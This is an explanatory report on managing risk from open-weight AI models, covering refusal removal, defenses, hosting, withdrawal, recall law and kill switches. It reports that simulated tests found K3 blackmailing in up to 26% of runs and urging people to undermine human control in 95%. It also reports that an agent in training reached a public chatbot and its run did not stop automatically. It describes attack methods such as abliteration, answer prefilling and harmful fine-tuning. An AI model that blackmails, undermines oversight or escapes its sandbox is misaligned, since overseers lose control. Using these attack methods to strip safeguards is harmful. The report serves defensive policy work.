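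K3 was less capable than the best American models. On average, it completed 17 of the 32 steps of the network attack, compared with 28.5 for those models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. But the testers had switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure what they could do. The public gets those models with the safeguards on, whereas anyone with the hardware can run K3 without any. The results are preliminary and based on a small number of tests.

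K3 does refuse many harmful requests in conversation. In *Kimi K3 Safety Audit*, Agarwal (2026) ran the official weights without an outside filter, and the model refused 86.5% of unsafe prompts. This result may differ from the government tests because a question about a crime looks more suspicious than a programming task that involves breaking into a computer. A developer that tests only questions and answers can miss this difference.

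### What it costs to remove refusals

Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, studies "abliteration," which edits a model's weights to remove refusals without ordinary retraining. For a model of moderate size, this takes only a few hundred prompts and a single GPU, and free tools automate the work.

Young also tested whether newer models resist these edits better. Young compared five pairs of older and newer models with 4 to 32 billion weights, gave each edit the same search budget, and counted how many of 972 harmful prompts the edited models still refused. With the established methods, the newer model's refusal rate ranged from 1 percentage point lower than the older one's to 37 points higher. With a more recent method, it ranged from 26 points lower to 34 points higher. Only one of the increases, for the OLMo models, clearly exceeded the variation between repeated runs. The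 results also depended on the prompts. Google's newer Gemma model seemed more resistant than the older one overall, but the difference came from requests for malicious code and reversed on the public prompt collections.

An attacker could also search for longer than Young did, and fewer refusals might then survive. An operator has no good reason to assume that an open-weight model will keep its refusals just because it is newer.

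The largest models are harder to modify. K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which take up about 1,400 gigabytes at four bits each. That would fill the memory of ten Nvidia H200 GPUs, leaving no room for a conversation. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026) concludes that, for the largest models, most of this risk comes from well-resourced attackers. But it also notes that one professional team can remove the safeguards and publish the modified model for everyone else. Many edited models are already on Hugging Face, a website where people share models, so someone who wants one may not have to make it themselves.

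An edited model isn't necessarily good at what it now agrees to do. Young cites an experiment in which an edit raised compliance with unsafe requests from 10% to 47% but raised the score on a security task only from 0.46 to 0.50. Removing refusals mostly exposes knowledge the model already had, so the developer's choice of training data is very important.

### Whether anyone can patch an open-weight model

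Researchers disagree about whether open-weight models can be fixed after release. In their post on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Struppek and colleagues wrote that "deployed checkpoints of open-weight models cannot be patched post-release." A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights. Arif and colleagues, who developed the trained safety prefix, argue that vendors can patch language models much as they patch software.

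Arif and colleagues and FAR.AI consider different operators. In Arif and colleagues' scenario, customers who want a fix report a problem, the vendor trains a prefix, and the customers load it beside their existing model. FAR.AI is concerned with an attacker who has a copy of the model and a jailbreak that works on it. This attacker gains nothing from a patch and can choose not to load it. A hospital can therefore patch its copy of a model without affecting a criminal's unpatched copy of the same weights.

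The comparison with software works best when a fix protects the operator. People install a browser update because it protects their own computer from strangers, and a fix for prompt injection protects the operator in a similar way. A fix that stops a model from explaining how to make a weapon mainly protects other people, and someone who wants the explanation has a reason to avoid the fix. Open-weight developers can therefore expect much better uptake for fixes that protect the operator, at least among operators who hear about them.

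### Why people want weights that others can't change

The freedom to decline an update is also a reason to choose an open-weight model. App developers who relied on Apple's model could not keep the old version when version 26.4 began refusing their users' requests. A hospital that has spent months testing an open-weight model can keep the exact version it tested. A researcher can repeat an experiment years later on the same weights, and a user needn't worry that a company or government will quietly change the model's answers on a political subject.

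If developers could force safety updates onto every copy, whoever controlled the update channel could also use it to add surveillance, remove a feature or insert a backdoor. A criminal who broke into the channel could reach every copy at once. Some operators would accept these risks to get faster fixes, as most phone owners do. Others, such as a newspaper that uses a local model to read leaked documents, might reasonably refuse.

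Open weights also help people who work on safety. Outsiders can check a developer's claims and study its models' internal activity, and much of the research on filters, prefixes and steering needs this access. Tse and colleagues add that people can run open-weight models without an internet connection, keep sensitive data on their own machines, and adapt the models to languages that large companies neglect. Z.AI, one of the two organizations behind their framework, publishes open-weight models and so has an interest in the conclusion, but these benefits are easy to verify.

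Open-weight models can help defenders as well as attackers. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports Moonshot's argument that open weights let more organizations inspect and secure their own software, including old systems that get little attention. In *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026), Chatham House argues that a British ban on Chinese open-weight models would most hurt firms that can't afford the fees of the largest American companies. It cites an estimate that about 80% of startups using open models depend on Chinese ones.

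These arguments are strong for most models but weaker for one that could give substantial new help to someone building a biological weapon, since the benefits to a small business wouldn't offset harm on that scale. Tse and colleagues recommend comparing each release with what people can already get elsewhere. If a new model only matches tools that are already cheap and available, publishing it adds little risk. They also warn that many small increases in risk can add up to a large one, even if each looks acceptable compared with the last.

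### What the developer can still do

Many operators will use a model with few changes, so a developer can improve safety somewhat by making the safe setup the default. The download can include a system prompt and a filter that is already switched on. SPLX's tests of Kimi K2 showed that even a basic system prompt can add a lot of protection, which an operator who downloads only the weights doesn't get. Tse and colleagues acknowledge that anyone with the weights can easily disable a guard model, but they expect one to prevent accidental misuse, deter unskilled attackers and give other developers something to build on.

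When a new jailbreak appears, the developer can publish an advisory, as software companies do for security flaws. The advisory should identify the affected versions, say how serious the problem is and link to a tested filter, adapter or new set of weights, but it doesn't need to include the attack. FAR.AI tells developers about weaknesses they can patch, and shares unpatched or unpatchable ones with the wider community. Disclosure makes sense for open weights because keeping quiet doesn't repair any copies and leaves cooperating operators unaware that they need another safeguard. Because attackers also read advisories, the developer should have the remedy ready before publishing if it can.

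Thousands of products can share one open-weight model, and Tse and colleagues point out that a flaw in it can cause related failures in all of them. Modified versions of the model are harder to patch because an adapter is tied to particular weights. The developer could give the makers of popular versions its training examples so they can train their own patches.

Finding those makers is difficult. Software that infers which base model a variant came from could help compile a list of them. It would miss private copies, and someone who wanted to hide a model's origin could probably defeat it, but most cooperating operators have no reason to hide where their models came from.

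### Hosts and hubs

Some companies run open-weight models on their own servers and sell access to them. These hosts can do almost everything the provider of a closed model can. A host can install a filter for all its customers in one day, look for patterns of abuse and close accounts. It can also prevent customers from writing the start of the model's answer. DeepSeek's official service let customers do this when FAR.AI tested V4-Pro, so a feature of the host can create a weakness that people associate with downloaded weights.

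How much protection hosts can provide depends on how much use passes through them, and there seem to be no public figures for this. Websites that distribute models count downloads, but one download may serve a single hobbyist or a company with a million customers. Hosts probably matter most for the largest models, since few people own enough GPUs to run K3. A model with 3 billion weights will run on a phone or laptop without a host.

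Suppose that hosts handle a share $h$ of harmful requests, that their fix stops a share $e$ of those, and that attackers successfully repeat a share $m$ of the blocked requests somewhere else. The overall reduction in harmful answers is then

$$R = h\,e\,(1-m)$$

If $h$ is 80%, $e$ is 90% and nobody goes elsewhere, the reduction is 72%. If attackers succeed elsewhere with half of the blocked requests, it falls to 36%. The most determined people are probably the most likely to switch, so the reduction in serious harm could be even smaller.

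Agarwal's audit of K3 compared Moonshot's own service with the official weights running on another company's servers, where no outside filter was active. The comparison gives a rough idea of how much the setup matters.

| Result | Moonshot's service | Official weights on another host |
|---|---|---|
| Outside filter | On | None |
| Written reasoning before answers | On | Off |
| Unsafe prompts refused | 98% | 86.5% |
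| Harmless prompts refused | 70% | 4% |
| Blackmail in a simulated scenario | 4% | 22–26% |
| Attempts to persuade people to undermine human control | 7% | 95% |

The first setup looks much safer, but the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference the filter caused, because the model could also reason in writing before it answered on Moonshot's service but not on the other host. That could easily affect the last two rows. The refusal rates are easier to interpret because most of the harmless prompts on Moonshot's service came back with empty answers, which Agarwal attributes to the filter. On these figures, Moonshot's service refused 11.5 percentage points more of the unsafe prompts than the other host, and 66 points more of the harmless ones.

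A filter this strict could drive ordinary customers to a host without one, or to running the model themselves. To measure a filter's effect, a host should test the same weights at the same reasoning setting and change only the filter. The second column gives some indication of how safe the model is without a filter, although a person running the weights themselves could make it safer or less safe.

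Hubs such as Hugging Face and ModelScope store model files for download. A hub can display an advisory on a model's page, offer the patched version first and require users to identify themselves before downloading a risky model. It can also remove files, but this doesn't affect copies people already have. Tse and colleagues describe hubs and hosts as the main remaining places to control access after release.

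Hubs have trouble tracking modified versions of a model. A developer's original license may forbid certain uses, but somebody may upload an altered copy without that restriction. Hubs also distribute models that lack refusals, sometimes for legitimate research. Young published most of the edited models from the study but withheld five based on Gemma-2-27B. To limit such models, a hub could ask uploaders to name the base model and describe their changes, then test a sample for missing refusals. This would make the models harder to find, though people could still share them in other ways.

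### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model

Before release, a developer can protect every future copy by leaving dangerous material out of the training data. Removing a model's refusals doesn't enable it to explain something it never learned how to do.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this on models with 6.9 billion weights. They searched the training documents for terms related to biological threats. Their strictest filter removed every document with at least two such terms, about 8% of the total. A milder version ran some of these documents through a classifier and kept those classified as harmless. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation used in training.

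The filtered models scored about as well as an unfiltered one on general knowledge, but did no better than chance on the harder version of a test about biological threats. The researchers then tried to teach them the missing material with 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtering remained effective, whereas earlier defenses had usually failed within a few hundred steps.

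The attack took about 17 hours on two H200 GPUs, which costs $136 at an assumed price of $4 per GPU-hour. The attack text was less than 0.06% as long as the 550 billion tokens used to train the models. Filtering makes an attack considerably more expensive, but a government or a rich criminal group could afford much more training.

Attackers can also supply the missing information. When O'Brien and colleagues put a relevant passage in the prompt, the filtered models could use it to answer questions. Circuit breaking, an additional defense that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful topics, prevented this, but on its own it quickly failed after fine-tuning on harmless text. No combination of defenses withstood fine-tuning and supplied passages together, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists this kind of attack as unsolved.

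That weakness matters less if the attacker already has the right document, because they could read it themselves. The model might still help by finding documents and combining them. Human experts search their own fields better than novices do, and a model without the relevant knowledge might also search less well, but *Open Technical Problems* reports no known direct test of this in large models.

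Filtering works less well for skills that have many ordinary uses. Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data of K3.1 Pro but wanted to keep the model's general programming ability. On Moonshot's test of exploiting software flaws, the released model solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained on the unfiltered data, so it failed about twice as often. Despite the filtering, it did much better than its predecessor, K3, which had solved only 33.3% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

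By Moonshot's count, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, a rival open model, solved 85.7%. The filtering therefore moved K3.1 Pro from above that model to below it, which fits Moonshot's stated aim of not extending "the absolute frontier of cyber capability" with open weights. The filtering presumably didn't remove anything K3 had already learned, because Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as K3 with more training after the pretraining stage.

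Some harms require no special knowledge. A model that can write a polite email can also write a fraudulent one, and no developer could filter everything a swindler might use out of the training data. For these harms, the only protection in the weights is the model's trained refusals.

### Training refusals to survive tampering

Developers have tried to make refusals harder to remove. One method, TAR, simulates attacks during training and adjusts the weights so that the model still refuses afterward. Another, SEAM, is designed to make harmful fine-tuning damage the model's other abilities.

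SEAM relies on a simple property of training. Let $L_{\text{ok}}$ measure the model's error on harmless tasks, and let $g_{\text{ok}}$ be its gradient, the direction of change in the weights that increases this error fastest. Let $g_{\text{harm}}$ be the corresponding gradient for harmful answers. An attacker who trains the model to give harmful answers moves the weights a small distance $\eta$ against $g_{\text{harm}}$, and the error on harmless tasks becomes approximately

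$$L_{\text{ok}}(\theta - \eta\, g_{\text{harm}}) \approx L_{\text{ok}}(\theta) - \eta\, g_{\text{harm}} \cdot g_{\text{ok}}$$

SEAM trains the weights until the two gradients point in nearly opposite directions. Their product is then negative, so the last term increases the error. The attacker gets a more compliant model that is worse at everything else.

This defense assumes the attacker will follow the gradient, and abliteration doesn't. Kuo and colleagues applied abliteration to Llama-3.1-8B with and without the two defenses. They tried up to 96 versions of the edit and counted a request as successful if any version worked.

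| Requests | No extra defense: before edit | After | SEAM: before edit | After | TAR: before edit | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 13% | 85% | 2% | 73% | 5% | 26% |
| AdvBench | 5% | 97% | 0% | 96% | 4% | 62% |
| HarmBench | 7% | 97% | 1% | 93% | 29% | 33% |

An attacker wouldn't need all 96 versions. With only five, chosen in advance on other prompts, the success rate against SEAM was still 69% to 95%. TAR did better, but its results are less certain because another table in the paper lists a 77% success rate on HarmBench for what appears to be the same full search. Kuo and colleagues also trained models to resist this kind of edit, which lowered the success rates of their attacks by 10–20%.

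In the study behind the University of Waterloo's report, Hossain and colleagues tested a wider range of attacks on 21 open-weight models. They counted only attacks that left a model with at least nine-tenths of its score on a general-knowledge test, because a ruined model would be little use to an attacker. A judge scored the harmfulness of the answers from 0 to 1. For every model, the most effective attack produced a score above 0.74.

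Five of those models included extra defenses. TAR lowered the worst score by 0.12, but even before any attack, the TAR model's accuracy on the knowledge test was about 18%, compared with 45% for the undefended model. Most of that drop came from wrong answers and some from answers in the wrong format, so few operators would choose such a model.

The defenses did help against weak attacks. One called Booster cut the harmfulness score on Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07 when the attacker was limited to 64 training steps and a small share of harmful data. Against a full-strength attack, the score was at least 0.82 for every model and defense in that comparison. Such defenses may therefore be more useful for preventing accidental damage than for stopping a determined attacker. These results support Özcan and colleagues' description of such safeguards as early-stage and technically demanding.

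### Using the time before the weights come out

A developer can run a model on its own servers before publishing the weights. During that time, the developer can still fix a weakness for all users by retraining the model. According to Tse and colleagues, Z.AI did something similar with GLM-5.3. Selected security partners tested the model first, other users then got access through Z.AI's service, and the company published the weights after finishing its safety evaluations.

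Outside testers may have little time to find problems before a developer publishes a model's weights. K3 was available for 11 days before Moonshot published its weights, and UK AISI and CAISI first published their assessment only four days before that release. Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro on October 23 and promised the weights by November 4, but FAR.AI's test results did not appear until November 9. A developer that expects outside testers to find problems should give them access earlier and wait for their results before setting a release date for the weights.

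The developer should test a copy of the model with its refusals removed, because somebody will probably remove them soon after release. If that copy would give dangerous help beyond what people can already get, a better filter or system prompt won't make the release safe. The developer can retrain the model without the dangerous material, or keep the weights on its own servers, where it can still update the safeguards.

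## Withdrawing an old model version

Sometimes no filter, prompt or adapter makes an old model safe enough, and the only option left is to stop people from using it. But "withdrawing" a model can mean several things, some of which leave every existing copy running.

| Act | Who can do it | How it works | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ending support | Whoever makes the fixes | The vendor announces a date after which it will make no more | The model keeps running while people find new jailbreaks |
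| Stopping new downloads | Developer, hub or app store | It deletes the file or refuses to approve new installations | Existing copies still work, and their holders can upload them elsewhere |
| Disabling a feature remotely | Vendor or app developer | A server setting or system update turns the feature off | Offline devices don't get the instruction, and modified software ignores it |
| Making a copy expire | Whoever writes the software that loads the model | The software checks a signed date, a license or a key before running the model | Someone who extracts the weights can run them in other software |
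| Legal recall | The company responsible, sometimes at a regulator's request | The company disables the product, takes it out of service or gets it back | Owners don't respond, or nobody knows who they are |

Ending support does the least for safety. It can increase the danger, because a jailbreak that appears afterward will work for as long as anyone uses the model. It helps mainly when the announcement persuades people to switch.

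Stopping new downloads limits how far a model spreads, but doesn't affect people who already have it. Apple, for example, can stop approving installations of an old iOS version and the model that comes with it, but a phone already running that version keeps running it.

### Making a copy expire

The simplest method is a signed expiry date. The vendor signs a small file containing the date, and the software will not load the model after that date or if the signature is invalid. This works even on a talking doll that never connects to the internet, provided the doll has a reliable clock. But the vendor has to choose the date at the factory, before anyone knows whether or when the model will become unsafe.

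A license check is more flexible. Suppose a phone needs a signed permission to run the model, each permission lasts 30 days, and the phone fetches a new one every day it is online. To withdraw the model, the vendor stops issuing permissions and tells connected phones to stop immediately. A phone without a connection keeps running the model until its last permission expires, at most 30 days later. If permissions lasted three days, the vendor could finish the withdrawal sooner, but someone offline on a week's hiking trip would lose the model on the fourth day even if nothing was wrong with it.

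An owner can try to extend a permission by setting the phone's clock back. To prevent this, the software can store the latest date the clock has shown and block the model from running if the clock shows an earlier one.

The vendor can also encrypt the weights and keep the key in a protected part of the phone's hardware. Revoking the key then makes the stored file useless. But the phone has to decrypt the weights to run the model, so someone who breaks the phone's protections can copy the decrypted weights from memory. That copy will run in other software indefinitely, even after the vendor revokes the key.

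Vendors have to build in an expiry date or a server check before people download the model, because they can't add one to copies already downloaded. An ordinary file of open weights can't run either check, since it contains only numbers and no program. The software that loads the file could run these checks, but the person using it can usually choose different software.

### Turning off a hosted model

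A company that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it completely, provided nobody else has the weights. Companies usually give customers notice first. In July 2023, OpenAI gave developers about six months' notice that it would shut down text-davinci-003 and several other old models on January 4, 2024.

Some hosts replace an old model without breaking their customers' software. According to DeepInfra's *runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5*, the company has replaced Stable Diffusion 1.5, a 2022 image generator, because few customers used it. Requests for the old model still work, but DeepInfra sends them to a newer one and asks customers to update their code. A customer who misses the notice could be using a model they have never tested, so hosts should warn customers directly when they redirect requests.

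Emergency shutdowns can be much faster. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks the company's research jobs and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop the job. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), the software checks whether a job still has permission to run each time it requests output from a model. The delay of up to 35 seconds arises because the software temporarily stores these permissions instead of looking them up every time. Control Room covers research, and OpenAI's public services have their own means of shutting models down.

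The phone permission in the earlier example works in much the same way but lasts 30 days. OpenAI can use a very short delay because its servers are always connected, whereas people expect an on-device model to work offline, such as on a plane.

The 35 seconds also don't include the time needed to notice a problem and decide to act. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, describes an incident that September, before OpenAI announced Control Room. An AI agent in training found a way to send questions to a chatbot on the public internet. An alert went off about 12 minutes after the agent's first successful query, and an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. The training run should then have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert. A vendor with an off switch therefore needs to practice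 using it and decide beforehand who may use it.

### Gemma and Stable Diffusion 1.5

Two attempts to withdraw models with downloadable weights had much less effect. Android Authority's *Google's AI just talked its way into maybe its biggest trouble yet* (2025) reports that Gemma, Google's family of open-weight models, made a false claim about Senator Marsha Blackburn. Google then removed Gemma from AI Studio, a website where developers can try out its models, but developers could still use Gemma through Google's programming interface.

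The problem was a fabricated criminal allegation, but the same limits would apply to a jailbreak. TechRadar's *Google shutters developer-only Gemma AI model* quotes Google's explanation that non-developers had been asking Gemma factual questions in AI Studio, a use the company never intended. Removing the model from AI Studio made sense for this misuse because it closed an easy route for casual users.

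The withdrawal did not affect copies elsewhere. In a letter to Google on November 19, Senator Marsha Blackburn (2025) objected that developers had already put Gemma's weights into hundreds of applications. She wrote that more than 200 million people had downloaded Gemma, though this figure probably counts downloads, many of them by the same people or by automated systems. She told Google to shut its models down completely until it could control them. Google could have closed its own interface and download pages, but it could not shut down weights running on other people's computers.

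Blackburn also pointed out that Gemini, Google's main consumer model, didn't invent an allegation when asked the same question. One question is weak evidence about how often either model makes things up. Still, if Gemini had safeguards that would have prevented the error, offering them to developers who use Gemma could have helped more people than removing Gemma from one website.

A year earlier, Runway had withdrawn Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face more completely, by deleting the whole page it had published. In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory had reported that LAION, a database used to train image generators, contained links to suspected child sexual abuse images. The Observatory identified an old version of Stable Diffusion as the most popular model for generating explicit images. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers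 say* reports that Runway removed this version in August 2024, days after a researcher asked why it was still available. Runway described the removal as a "planned deprecation" of models and code it no longer actively maintained.

After Runway removed Stable Diffusion v1.5, other people soon posted copies. Hugging Face's *SD v1.5* lists a community copy last updated on September 7, 2024, nine days after the removal. That copy was still online in November 2025, listed with a figure of 2.36 million that appears to be its download count. Another uploader describes their page, Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1.5*, as an archive of what Runway took down.

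Removing Stable Diffusion v1.5 from Runway's page mostly inconvenienced people whose software downloaded it from there. In the discussion *runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 taken down*, the user muhammad-mujtaba-ai told users of another model that the original was gone and to use a different copy. Someone who wanted the model for abuse could also switch to another copy.

Hugging Face could have removed the copies too, and a hub that recognizes exact copies of a file can do this automatically. But small changes to the file would defeat such a check, and people can move to another site. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes how users uploaded more than 5,000 image models to Hugging Face after another site, Civitai, banned them. Removal is most effective when the major hubs act together before many people have copies.

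### Withdrawal and recall in EU law

Article 3 of the EU's AI Act distinguishes between withdrawal and recall. Withdrawal is any measure meant to prevent an AI system in the supply chain from reaching the market. Recall is any measure meant to get a system back from its deployers, take it out of service or disable it. Deleting a download page would therefore be a withdrawal, and switching off the model on customers' devices would be a recall.

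Both definitions cover measures that aim at the result, even if they don't achieve it. A provider that asked every known customer to delete a model would arguably have carried out a recall, even if half of them ignored the request. Recall applies to systems made available to deployers, and the Act's definition of a deployer excludes anyone using AI for a personal, non-professional activity. The definition therefore covers a hospital that runs a downloaded model but not a hobbyist who runs the same file at home.

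Under the EU AI Act, high-risk systems include AI for certain sensitive uses, such as hiring, and AI in some regulated products. *Article 20* requires a provider that has reason to think its high-risk system violates the Act to immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate, and to inform distributors and, where applicable, deployers. A company that builds an open-weight model into a high-risk product is normally that product's provider, so it would have this duty even if another company trained the model.

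According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 20*, the duty doesn't start until December 2, 2027, for the sensitive uses listed in one annex to the Act, and August 2, 2028, for the products covered by another. A phone feature that summarizes email probably wouldn't be high-risk.

General-purpose models have separate rules. According to the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission may ask a model's provider to restrict its supply, withdraw it or recall it, where this is necessary and appropriate. The Commission's AI Office can first discuss the problem with the provider. If the model poses a systemic risk and the provider offers to reduce that risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter. Article 101 allows the Commission to fine a provider that doesn't comply with a request.

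It isn't clear what recalling a model would involve, because Article 3 defines withdrawal and recall only for AI systems. The Commission could presumably ask a developer to delete its download pages, notify known users and disable any copies it controls. But Article 93 applies only to providers, so the Commission can't use it to order a hobbyist to delete a downloaded copy.

### Shutdown laws in the United States

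American proposals have focused on models that developers still control. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down fully. The final text limited this duty to models and derivatives under the developer's control, so it wouldn't have required anyone to build an off switch into downloaded weights. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

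Newsom returned to the idea in an executive order in September 2026 (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). He asked experts to consider a shutoff but didn't yet require one (CBS News, *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*).

The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in Congress, would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). The Department of Homeland Security could order a company to use that ability. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that defying an emergency order could cost $20 million a day. At the end of November, the bill was still in committee.

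The bill would probably not affect most of the models that are hardest to update. According to Broadband Breakfast, it covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train, and a company offering one to others must have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. A small phone model probably costs far less to train, and a free download may earn its developer very little. The government's power would also depend on a "loss-of-control scenario," in which a model takes a risky action that its developer didn't intend (Rozen, 2026, *AI 'kill switch' bill floated by US House lawmakers*). The bill's sponsors were responding to an AI agent that broke into another company's systems, which is different from a person using a jailbreak to get instructions for a crime.

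### What open-weight licenses allow

Some licenses give the developer a right to restrict use of a model after release. The CreativeML OpenRAIL-M license, which covers Stable Diffusion 1.5, reserves the right to restrict use that violates its terms, "remotely or otherwise," and requires users to make reasonable efforts to run the latest version. Google's terms for Gemma 3 contain a similar clause about remote restriction. Meta's license for Llama 3.1 allows the company to end the agreement with someone who breaks its terms, and that person must then delete the model.

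These clauses don't give the developer a technical means of stopping anyone, and they mostly apply when the user has done something wrong. If researchers published a serious jailbreak for Llama, Meta couldn't use the termination clause to make a hospital that had followed the license stop running the model. The requirement to use the latest version is more helpful here because it applies even to users who have followed the rules, who are also the most likely to comply.

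Other licenses give the developer even less control. OpenAI released its gpt-oss models under Apache 2.0, which grants a perpetual and irrevocable copyright license. OpenAI can stop distributing the weights, but it can't revoke the license for people who already have a copy and follow the terms.

A developer that wants the option to recall a model could write a license that ends when the developer declares a version unsafe. Criminals would ignore the license, but hospitals and companies would have a reason to switch, since their lawyers would insist on it. However, those organizations would be reluctant to build anything important on a model that its developer could withdraw at any time.

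### When to withdraw a model

An operator or vendor should withdraw a model when the expected harm with the best available fix exceeds the cost of losing the model. The comparison has to allow for copies that the withdrawal doesn't reach and for what people use afterward. If $H$ is the expected yearly harm with the fix in place, the rule is

$$\text{withdraw if}\quad r H > L + S$$

Here $r$ is the share of the harm that comes from copies the withdrawal would disable. $L$ is the value of the functions people lose, and $S$ is the harm those people cause or suffer with whatever they use instead.

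Suppose an old model runs on 1,000,000 phones. Even with the best filter, it contributes to 40 serious incidents a year, at an average cost of $50,000 each. The total harm is $2 million a year, or $2 per phone. Withdrawal would disable the model on 900,000 phones and, if the harm is spread evenly, prevent $1.8 million of it. The costs of withdrawal depend on what those 900,000 people do after they lose the model.

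| What people do after the withdrawal | People | Yearly cost per person | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move to a newer, safer model | 630,000 | $0.50 in remaining harm | $315,000 |
| Lose a function they need | 180,000 | $5 in lost use | $900,000 |
| Move to a less safe model | 90,000 | $8 in harm | $720,000 |
| Total | 900,000 | | $1,935,000 |

Withdrawing the model would cost $135,000 more than it would save, so the vendor should keep the model and the filter. Only a tenth of users would move to a less safe model, but leaving them out of the calculation would have reversed the decision.

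If a new jailbreak defeated the filter and incidents rose to 200 a year, withdrawal would prevent $9 million of harm at the same cost of about $1.9 million, so the vendor should withdraw the model immediately. The break-even point is 43 incidents a year. Nobody can estimate incidents on private phones accurately enough to distinguish 43 from the original 40, so the first decision could easily be wrong.

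When the costs and benefits of withdrawal are this close, a vendor may do better by reducing the costs. If it offered a free replacement and half of the people who would otherwise move to a less safe model accepted it, the cost of withdrawal would fall to about $1.6 million. Withdrawal would then be worthwhile as long as the offer cost less than about $200,000 a year. Disabling only the feature that causes most of the incidents might be even better, since people could keep using the rest.

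The example probably overstates the benefits because the harm isn't spread evenly. If half of it comes from people who deliberately misuse the model, and they all find an equally useful substitute, withdrawal prevents only about $0.9 million of harm. For an open-weight model, $r$ may be close to zero once many people have copies. Removing the download page then prevents little harm, but it also costs little and may still be sensible if it keeps newcomers from choosing an unsafe model by accident.

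A small chance of a disaster can outweigh everything else in the calculation. A one-in-1,000 yearly chance of an event costing $10 billion adds $10 million to $H$, five times as much as all the ordinary incidents in the example. The chance may be far lower for a small phone model, but it could determine whether an operator should withdraw a very capable one. The operator should therefore estimate this chance separately, using the tests with safeguards removed as well as the number of past incidents.

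### Objections to a remote off switch

Many people will feel that a phone they paid for is theirs, and that its maker has no right to remove a feature years later. This objection is strongest when the danger falls mainly on the owner. If an old model is vulnerable to prompt injection, the vendor could explain the risk and let an adult owner accept it, perhaps with the model's access to email and health data turned off. The objection is weaker when the model could help its owner hurt someone else. Even then, the vendor should give notice where it can and compensate owners for what they lose.

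A vendor may also profit from withdrawing a model, because disabling it on old phones could lead people to buy new ones. The vendor therefore has an incentive to overestimate the harm the model causes and underestimate what people lose without it. Publishing its test results or asking an outside group to repeat the tests could make people less suspicious of its motives.

Reliability is a more practical problem. According to 凤凰网, Control Room refuses every request if it breaks down or someone tampers with it. This is sensible for research on powerful models, where an interruption does less harm than an uncontrolled agent, but it would be a bad choice for a device that helps a deaf person follow a conversation. The device should keep working through any likely outage, so its permissions need to last weeks or months, and it should have a simpler fallback that doesn't depend on the model.

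The vendor could also go out of business. If every device needs new permission each month, all of them will stop within a month of the last server closing, however safe the model is. One solution is to give another organization a copy of the signing key and the duty to continue renewals. Another is to let devices run indefinitely if the vendor disappears, but an attacker might then fake this by blocking the connection.

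Governments or criminals could also abuse an off switch. A government might order a company to disable a translation app during protests, and a criminal with the signing key could threaten to turn off a million devices unless paid. An off switch is less dangerous than a general update channel if the device accepts only an instruction to stop, because the person who controls it can't add surveillance or change the model's answers. The vendor can reduce the risk further by requiring signatures from, say, three of five people in different organizations, and by publishing every shutdown order. Collecting three signatures could take hours, but that delay usually matters little for a model on phones, since some of them will stay offline for weeks anyway.
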